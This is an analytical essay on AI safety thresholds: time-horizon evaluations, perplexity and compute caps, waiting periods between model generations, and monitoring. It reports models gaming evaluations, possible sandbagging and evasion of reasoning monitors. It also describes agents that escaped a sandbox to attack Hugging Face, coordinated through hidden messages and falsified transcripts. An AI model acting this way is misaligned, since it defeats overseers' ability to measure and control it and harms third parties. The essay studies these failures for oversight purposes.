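P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

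Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one-half, so a model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours. The model itself may finish or fail in a few minutes.

When METR (2026) applied this measure to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its practice submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

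| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

None of these ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underrate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The best choice also depends on the threshold, because getting round the marking is weak evidence about a model's ability to do research but quite good evidence that it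 can break into computers.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment was probably correct, but the trend supports it only if capabilities have not jumped suddenly, and detecting such a jump is one of the main reasons to test a model before release.

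METR was already running out of hard tasks. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, less than a fivefold range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a twelvefold range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them.

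A threshold based on time horizons depends on the level of the horizon, which is less reliable than the rate at which horizons grow. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's calculations with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

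A safety margin for time horizons would have to cover these errors and any progress between tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, at which horizons grow 2.8-fold in six months. The doubling time of 196 days that METR (2026) calculated for its full series would make that 1.9-fold. At the faster rate, a developer that tests every six months and allows for a 2.3-fold error needs a margin of about 6.5-fold. If it considered a 40-hour horizon dangerous, it would have to add safeguards at a measured horizon of about 6 hours. If that measurement were accurate, the safeguards would be in place about 11 months before they were needed.

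### Tasks that are easy to mark

Most of METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning needs a clear score, so developers also train models on such problems, and models may be unusually good at them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, capabilities on tasks with checkable answers were still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this work too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

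Results from inside OpenAI also suggest that standard tests overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Months earlier, METR's standard method had given both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 time horizons of 11 to 12 hours. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two estimates use different tasks and judge success differently. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

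If he is right, tests like METR's original ones will indicate that a model has crossed a threshold for automated research before it has. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where the real task is also easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or does not. Tests can also be too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. Once nearly every model gets full marks, evaluators have to write harder questions to distinguish a much more capable model from its predecessor.

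### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the model with a true success rate of 30 per cent recognises four tests out of five and fails those. Its average score will be 6 per cent, lower than the harmless model's score in the first table. Running more trials would make evaluators more confident in the 6 per cent estimate without bringing it closer to 30 per cent.

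Models are getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. These observations probably understate the problem, because a model's suspicion is easiest to count when the model writes it down.

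There is much less evidence that models use this awareness to hide dangerous abilities. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped persuade the evaluators that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This check depends on models writing down what they are doing, and OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model also scored slightly lower on the tests for OpenAI's High biological level. Mowshowitz worries that this could be sandbagging, though it could just as well be chance or a side effect of training.

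METR found the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that good behaviour in a test is a good sign. METR thinks that testing a model before release cannot settle the question, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

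### What "cannot rule out" means

Many tests end without a clear answer, and the developer then has to decide whether to take precautions or wait for proof that the model is dangerous. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it treated that uncertainty as a reason for precautions.

The difference is large when there are few trials. Suppose again that a success rate of 30 per cent is dangerous and that a model gets ten attempts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is above 30 per cent, evaluators need to see at least six successes. To rule out a rate of 30 per cent or more with the same confidence, they need to see none. Scores from one to five show neither. A developer that waits for proof of danger will treat those scores as safe, and has a 62 per cent chance of passing a model with a true rate of 50 per cent. If it instead acts whenever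 it cannot rule out the danger, it has a 65 per cent chance of flagging the harmless model with a 10 per cent success rate. With 50 trials, a developer following this second rule could accept up to nine successes and would have only a 2 per cent chance of flagging the harmless model.

Requiring safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out that a threshold has been crossed puts the burden of proof on the developer. If its tests are poor, it has to add safeguards that may be unnecessary, so it has a reason to pay for better tests. Waiting for proof of danger has the opposite effect, because a developer that tests badly can carry on as before. This seems a strong reason to prefer the cautious rule, at least when the harm would be catastrophic and only the developer can run the tests.

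The rule has drawbacks, though. Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a lot depends on how much confidence the developer demands. As models improve, developers may be able to rule out the danger for hardly any leading models. The rule would then in effect require safeguards on nearly all of them, and test results would make little difference. That may be acceptable if the safeguards are filters and monitoring. Halting development is much more expensive, and a company facing a halt will be tempted to conclude that it can rule out the danger.

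METR's November study of Anthropic shows that the result can depend on the rule used to judge it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic had therefore crossed the threshold if the rule is that a doubling cannot be ruled out, but not if the rule requires proof of one. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra thought the company seemed to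 have crossed it already.

Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic at all while it relies on the company's cooperation. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. The six will see more of the evidence, but Anthropic still decides whether it has met its own burden of proof.

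## Limits on training: compute caps, perplexity limits and waiting periods

Evaluators can test a model only after it has been at least partly trained. A limit on training applies earlier, because it stops developers from making models beyond a certain size or predictive accuracy. Nobody then has to show that such a model could help build a weapon, work out whether it is hiding that ability, or protect its weights from theft. But size and accuracy only loosely indicate what a model can do, so a model within the limit may still be dangerous.

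### Compute caps

A developer can estimate how much compute a pretraining run will need before buying any chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total number of operations, N the number of weights (or parameters) and D the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, which makes six. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

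6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Lawmakers like to use training compute because a regulator can check the figure against the chips and electricity a company used. Several laws use it to decide which developers have extra duties, but none of them caps training.

| Rule | Compute | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes a "systemic risk", so the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
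| President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer had to report its training plans and safety tests to the US government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ FLOP | Governments would prohibit the training run |

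The example run is above the European trigger but less than a fifth of the Californian one. It would have to be 56 times larger to reach Aguirre's training cap, which is a thousand times higher than the one in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Aguirre would also limit a running model to 10²⁰ operations a second, since a system that thinks much faster than people is harder to supervise.

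### How better algorithms erode a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency triples every year, the same model needs 3⁴ = 81 times less compute after four years. A model that would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, just reaching Aguirre's cap, would then take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the example run.

The result depends heavily on how much efficiency improves each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given predictive accuracy halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

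| Yearly gain | Reduction in compute after four years | Compute then needed for a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 11 times | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 64 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 times (Amodei's guess) | 256 times | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 776 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

All of these figures may be too low for a leading company in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If normal progress multiplies the effective scale of training by nine each year, threefold each from compute and efficiency, progress at 1.9 times that rate multiplies it by 9¹·⁹, or about 65. If compute still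 only triples, efficiency must be improving about 22-fold a year, and the 81-fold efficiency gain that would have weakened a fixed cap over four years would take 17 months. This conversion is rough, because METR measured test scores, which also reflect later training. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, efficiency could be improving anywhere from 6-fold to 240-fold a year.

A regulator could lower the cap on a schedule to compensate, but nobody knows the yearly gain well enough to set that schedule. A cap that falls quickly would also start to cover ordinary companies and university laboratories.

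Even a fixed cap would slow progress. In the example of normal progress, a company at the cap would improve threefold a year instead of ninefold, so it would need two years to make one year's progress. The cap would slow the company more if it covered research and not just individual training runs, because researchers need a lot of compute to find out which new algorithms work. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, considers it crucial to cover research. If a rule restricts only the models a company may train, he argues, the company will keep accumulating better algorithms. It could then make a sudden leap when the rule ends, or a rival could steal the algorithms and make the leap first. Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps to any limit on what models can do, whereas Amodei prefers capability thresholds set by an agency.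 Diario TI notes that Amodei does not suggest any values for them.

### Pachocki's proposal

A limit on predictive accuracy would avoid part of the erosion, because a model that reaches the limit with a clever algorithm and little compute has still reached it. The usual measure is log-perplexity, which is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

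T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given the tokens before it. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have an L of 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one-half would have an L of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is eᴸ, so the second model's perplexity is 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

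In OpenAI's post of 22 November 2026, Pachocki gave the company's scores on its main test text, its own internal code. The probabilities in the table below assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is conventional.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
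| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model he does not name | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", which he cannot specify |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and they started producing groundbreaking results once it switched to the model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki bases his forecast of a rapid series of advances in pretraining on this experience.

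The first of the common limits he proposes would combine perplexity with other measurements. Before crossing it, developers would have to reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He does not say what the first limit should be. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which may be a reason to set the limit above that range, but he doesn't propose that. According to Davidmanheim, OpenAI staff quickly replied to critics that this was not a specific proposal.

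A perplexity limit can be applied before training because perplexity is much easier to forecast than the abilities that come with it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final score on an internal codebase from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer can therefore estimate whether a planned run will cross a limit, and stop the run early if the estimate is wrong.

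Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes two METR staff who welcomed the idea. One was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, since efficiency gains seem to explain a large part of the recent acceleration. This advantage over compute depends on companies being able to compare their perplexity scores, which they can't do at present.

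### Comparing scores between companies

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies use different software, called tokenizers, to divide text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a passage into 250 tokens, and its model scores 0.76. The model's total error on the passage is 250 × 0.76 = 190. If another company's model predicts the passage equally well, its total error is also 190, but if its tokenizer splits the passage into 300 tokens, its score is 190 / 300 = 0.63. Under a rule that training must stop when the score falls to 0.70, only the first company could continue.

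Davidmanheim points out that this problem already exists, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Comparing error per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. This is easy to fix, as OpenAI staff said. Companies can divide the total error by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. If the passage has 1,000 characters, both models score 0.19.

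Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, and says that scores on code are a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. A model trained on a lot of similar code will do better on a coding test than an equally capable model trained mostly on prose. Developers would need a shared test with many kinds of text that none of them had used in training. OpenAI's internal code could not serve as that test because nobody else has it.

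A perplexity limit would also give companies a reason to make their models' scores worse. Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about, for instance by leaving text similar to the test text out of the training data. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agreed that a developer could easily manipulate it if it knew the test and was willing to cheat. An independent body could keep the test text secret and replace it regularly, but it would have to run the models itself, so developers would need to give it access.

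### Later training and the unknown floor

Perplexity leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that time OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, and they became much more capable. A perplexity limit set in 2023, a little below GPT-4's score, would have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but hardly anything else OpenAI released until 2026. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

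The shape of the graph might be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that it may not have corrected for the change. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement problem, and the test used little text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern, and the large gains from reasoning are well established in any case.

Pachocki does not name the other measurements that would make up for this gap. One option is a separate cap on the compute a developer uses for reinforcement learning, but it would erode like any other compute cap. Another is to test the finished model for dangerous abilities, but this brings back the testing difficulties that a limit on training was supposed to avoid. A perplexity limit therefore seems much more useful as an early trigger for closer scrutiny than as the only limit.

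The lowest possible score is also unknown, though it must be above 0 because text is partly unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. The table uses three invented floors to show how much the floor matters for a fall from 0.76 to 0.70. The last column assumes, roughly in line with published studies, that the avoidable error shrinks with the 0.15th power of effective compute.

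| Assumed floor | Avoidable error at 0.76 | Avoidable error at 0.70 | Increase in effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3 times |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 23 times |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 190 times |

The same step of 0.06 could represent a few months of progress or several years. If developers agreed on a series of evenly spaced limits, the last one could allow a far greater jump than the first. It would be safer to agree on one limit at a time and make each step smaller than the one before, at least until researchers can estimate the floor.

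### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea in a statement published on 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's post. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and, when used with other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared thresholds. Altman and Brockman want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

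They also want to limit how far superintelligence surpasses people, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Perplexity is a strange way to measure that gap. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at the task than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure AI overtook people years ago, at a level of ability that worried hardly anyone, so a different test would be needed to measure how far ahead of people a model is.

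Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal sets no initial limit, names nobody to verify compliance and includes no penalty for a developer that ignores it. The proposal also gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants a law. OpenAI complains in the statement that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, but an agreement that nobody verifies would leave it in much the same position.

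### A wait between generations

The waiting period in Amodei's essay of the same day would slow recursive self-improvement without limiting training. According to Diario TI, he wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for any model much more capable than its predecessors, with possible extensions by a qualified agency and an exemption for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time.

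A waiting period has little effect while people do most of the research, but it matters more as AI speeds that research up. Suppose a company takes 180 days to produce each generation of model, and a new model then makes the work ten times as fast. The next generation would take 18 days, a rate of about 20 a year. If work on capabilities stopped during the wait, the 14-day rule would allow about 11 generations a year, a 60-day rule about five and a 90-day rule about three. However fast the models became, a 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, and people would have those 90 days to study each model before it helped design the next one.

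Work would continue during the wait because the company could still use its older models, so it would lose only the extra help the newest model would have given. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from using AI. If that is right, removing all of the AI's contribution would reduce the speed-up from 1.9 times to about 1.2, and withholding only the newest model would reduce it by less.

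The length of the wait matters a great deal at Anthropic's present pace. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. With a 14-day wait, it could have used the July model for capabilities research by mid-August at the latest, in time to help with the other two. It would have had to wait until October under a 90-day rule, when the third model was finished or nearly finished. This assumes that each model was enough of an advance for the rule to apply.

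If the waiting period applies only to a "much more capable" model, a company could avoid it by training a series of models, each slightly better than the last. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed its waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

The exemption for safety work is harder to get right. It makes sense in principle, since the best model may also be the best tool for finding its own flaws. But a method for working out why a model makes mistakes can also show how to make it more capable, and Anthropic itself decides which kind of work it is doing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that Amodei's essay does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. A log of those jobs would be easy to keep, and an outside evaluator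 could inspect it.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Diario TI, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to this kind of work and plans to move more than 100 others, including some who lead capabilities research. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

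Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and, as WPXI reports, rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic may lose less than six weeks' progress, though, because its researchers can keep improving their algorithms while the training run is delayed. If efficiency triples every year, the January run will get about 14 per cent more out of the same compute than a November run would have. At the 22-fold rate, the gain is over 40 per cent.

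Outsiders also cannot confirm that the delay happened because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. A reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later training anyway. The three models it finished between July and October make this plausible. If so, the delay would have slowed the company very little.

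Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in its share-offering document of 26 October, that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, so even this critic believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. Another commenter argues that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public announcement. Neither point shows how long the delay was or what Anthropic would have done without it.

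Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid giving competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, according to a post by its co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduces. But competitors would learn very little about how to train a better model from the planned and actual start dates of a training run. Anthropic could show both dates to the METR staff working inside the company and let them publish whether the dates match its account.

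## Monitoring during training and use

Monitoring tracks what a model actually does, whereas capability thresholds and limits on training concern what it could do. Developers record a model's actions, and often its written reasoning, during training, testing and use by staff and customers. They look for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to reach the internet during a test that should have no connection. Monitoring may be the only way to catch harm from a model that hasn't crossed any threshold. But a developer can monitor only the copies it runs itself, not those that others run from stolen weights.

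### From signal to response

For monitoring to prevent harm, the model's behaviour has to leave a signal, software or staff have to detect it, someone has to decide that it is serious, and staff have to be able to stop the model. All of this has to happen before the harm does:

d + j + r < H

Here d is the time it takes to detect the signal, j the time people take to judge it, r the time they need to stop the model, and H the time from the signal to the harm. If H is six hours, an alert after ten minutes will not prevent the harm when the person who can stop the run does not read it until the next morning. A step can also fail outright. If each of the four steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴).

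### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the tests in an environment that should have had no internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents (running copies of a model that can use tools) exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of its production systems and copied four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

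OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in its technical report of 26 August. The table also includes what Hugging Face did, as reported by The Record in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and by the blogger Dubach.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet during training and left messages for one another | An internal OpenAI team | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the messages |
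| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool, then on-call staff | Staff traced the scan to the hacking test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Overloaded an internal service they had taken over | Monitoring software, then security staff | Staff shut the service down, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it |
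| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems | A security tool | OpenAI stopped the tests, connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced this on 21 July |

A different step failed each time. On 27 June detection worked, but staff let the run continue. They were testing hacking ability, so signs of hacking probably looked normal. On 5 July they responded by repairing one weakness, but the agents had found another by 8 July. Detection then failed. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face about 76 hours after they returned to the internet, and OpenAI's next alert came eight days after that. On 17 July OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

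The last alert came too late to prevent harm inside OpenAI as well. It went off at 12:03 on 19 July, and by 14:43 the agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. In their account, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic marking worked, because they wrongly assumed it would reject answers they had obtained improperly.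 Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers and may not have regarded this as cheating, but METR found that they had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing broken tasks would be a simple precaution, although agents will also meet impossible tasks in ordinary work.

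METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The scope was a bigger limitation because it excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. As a result, most of what the public knows about how staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI.

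### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, in which a second model reads the reasoning and can raise an alert. This gives people more time to respond, because a plan to break into a system may appear in the reasoning before the model tries it. Before the attack, OpenAI had used this monitoring mainly when its staff used models for coding, and much less in research, where the models had the fewest restraints. OpenAI found afterwards that a reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

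Reading the model's reasoning during training could also have revealed the problem. OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that its attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task had become more common as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded these attempts.

Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate, which METR did not check, is plausible but generous, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made it.

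The change in the burden of proof may matter more than the speed. On 27 June staff knew the alarm was real and still let the run continue. Under the new procedure, they would have had to pause it if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

False alarms make such a procedure time-consuming. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents in a week and its monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. Staff would have to examine 300 false alarms, which would take 150 hours at half an hour each, and they would be tempted to dismiss the next alert quickly. OpenAI reduces the load by requiring an immediate response only to the most severe alerts, but agents leaving each other notes in May might not have looked severe.

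The method also depends on models writing down what they are doing. The models in the July attack did so, and OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" about trying to deceive the automatic marking. This seems to be becoming less dependable, since GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitors better than its predecessor in some of OpenAI's tests. Training could make the problem worse if a developer penalises whatever the monitor catches, because a model can then score better by leaving the plan out of its written reasoning.

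Records of a model's actions are a useful second source, as long as the model cannot change them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors read a record separate from those transcripts, which would be a good reason for every developer to keep one.

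### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of OpenAI's finished models could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also cannot show whether a company's monitors cover every place where it runs a model, or what staff do when an alert arrives. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can check both. An evaluator at OpenAI could have read the record of the 27 June alert and asked why the run was continuing. Evaluators will usually be too slow to stop an attack in progress, so they are most useful for finding weaknesses in monitoring and alert response beforehand.

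Amodei proposed in September that every leading developer host such a team. The Indian Express reports that he wanted the evaluators to have desks, badges and company laptops, to check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, and to report incidents. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have made a weaker promise. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, they signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. A company could probably satisfy that agreement with occasional outside reviews.

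By December 2026 Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
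| Team and duration | Six people, as a continuing arrangement | Separate projects; Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, data and records, depending on the project |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance |
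| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project at OpenAI to examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. METR plans to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

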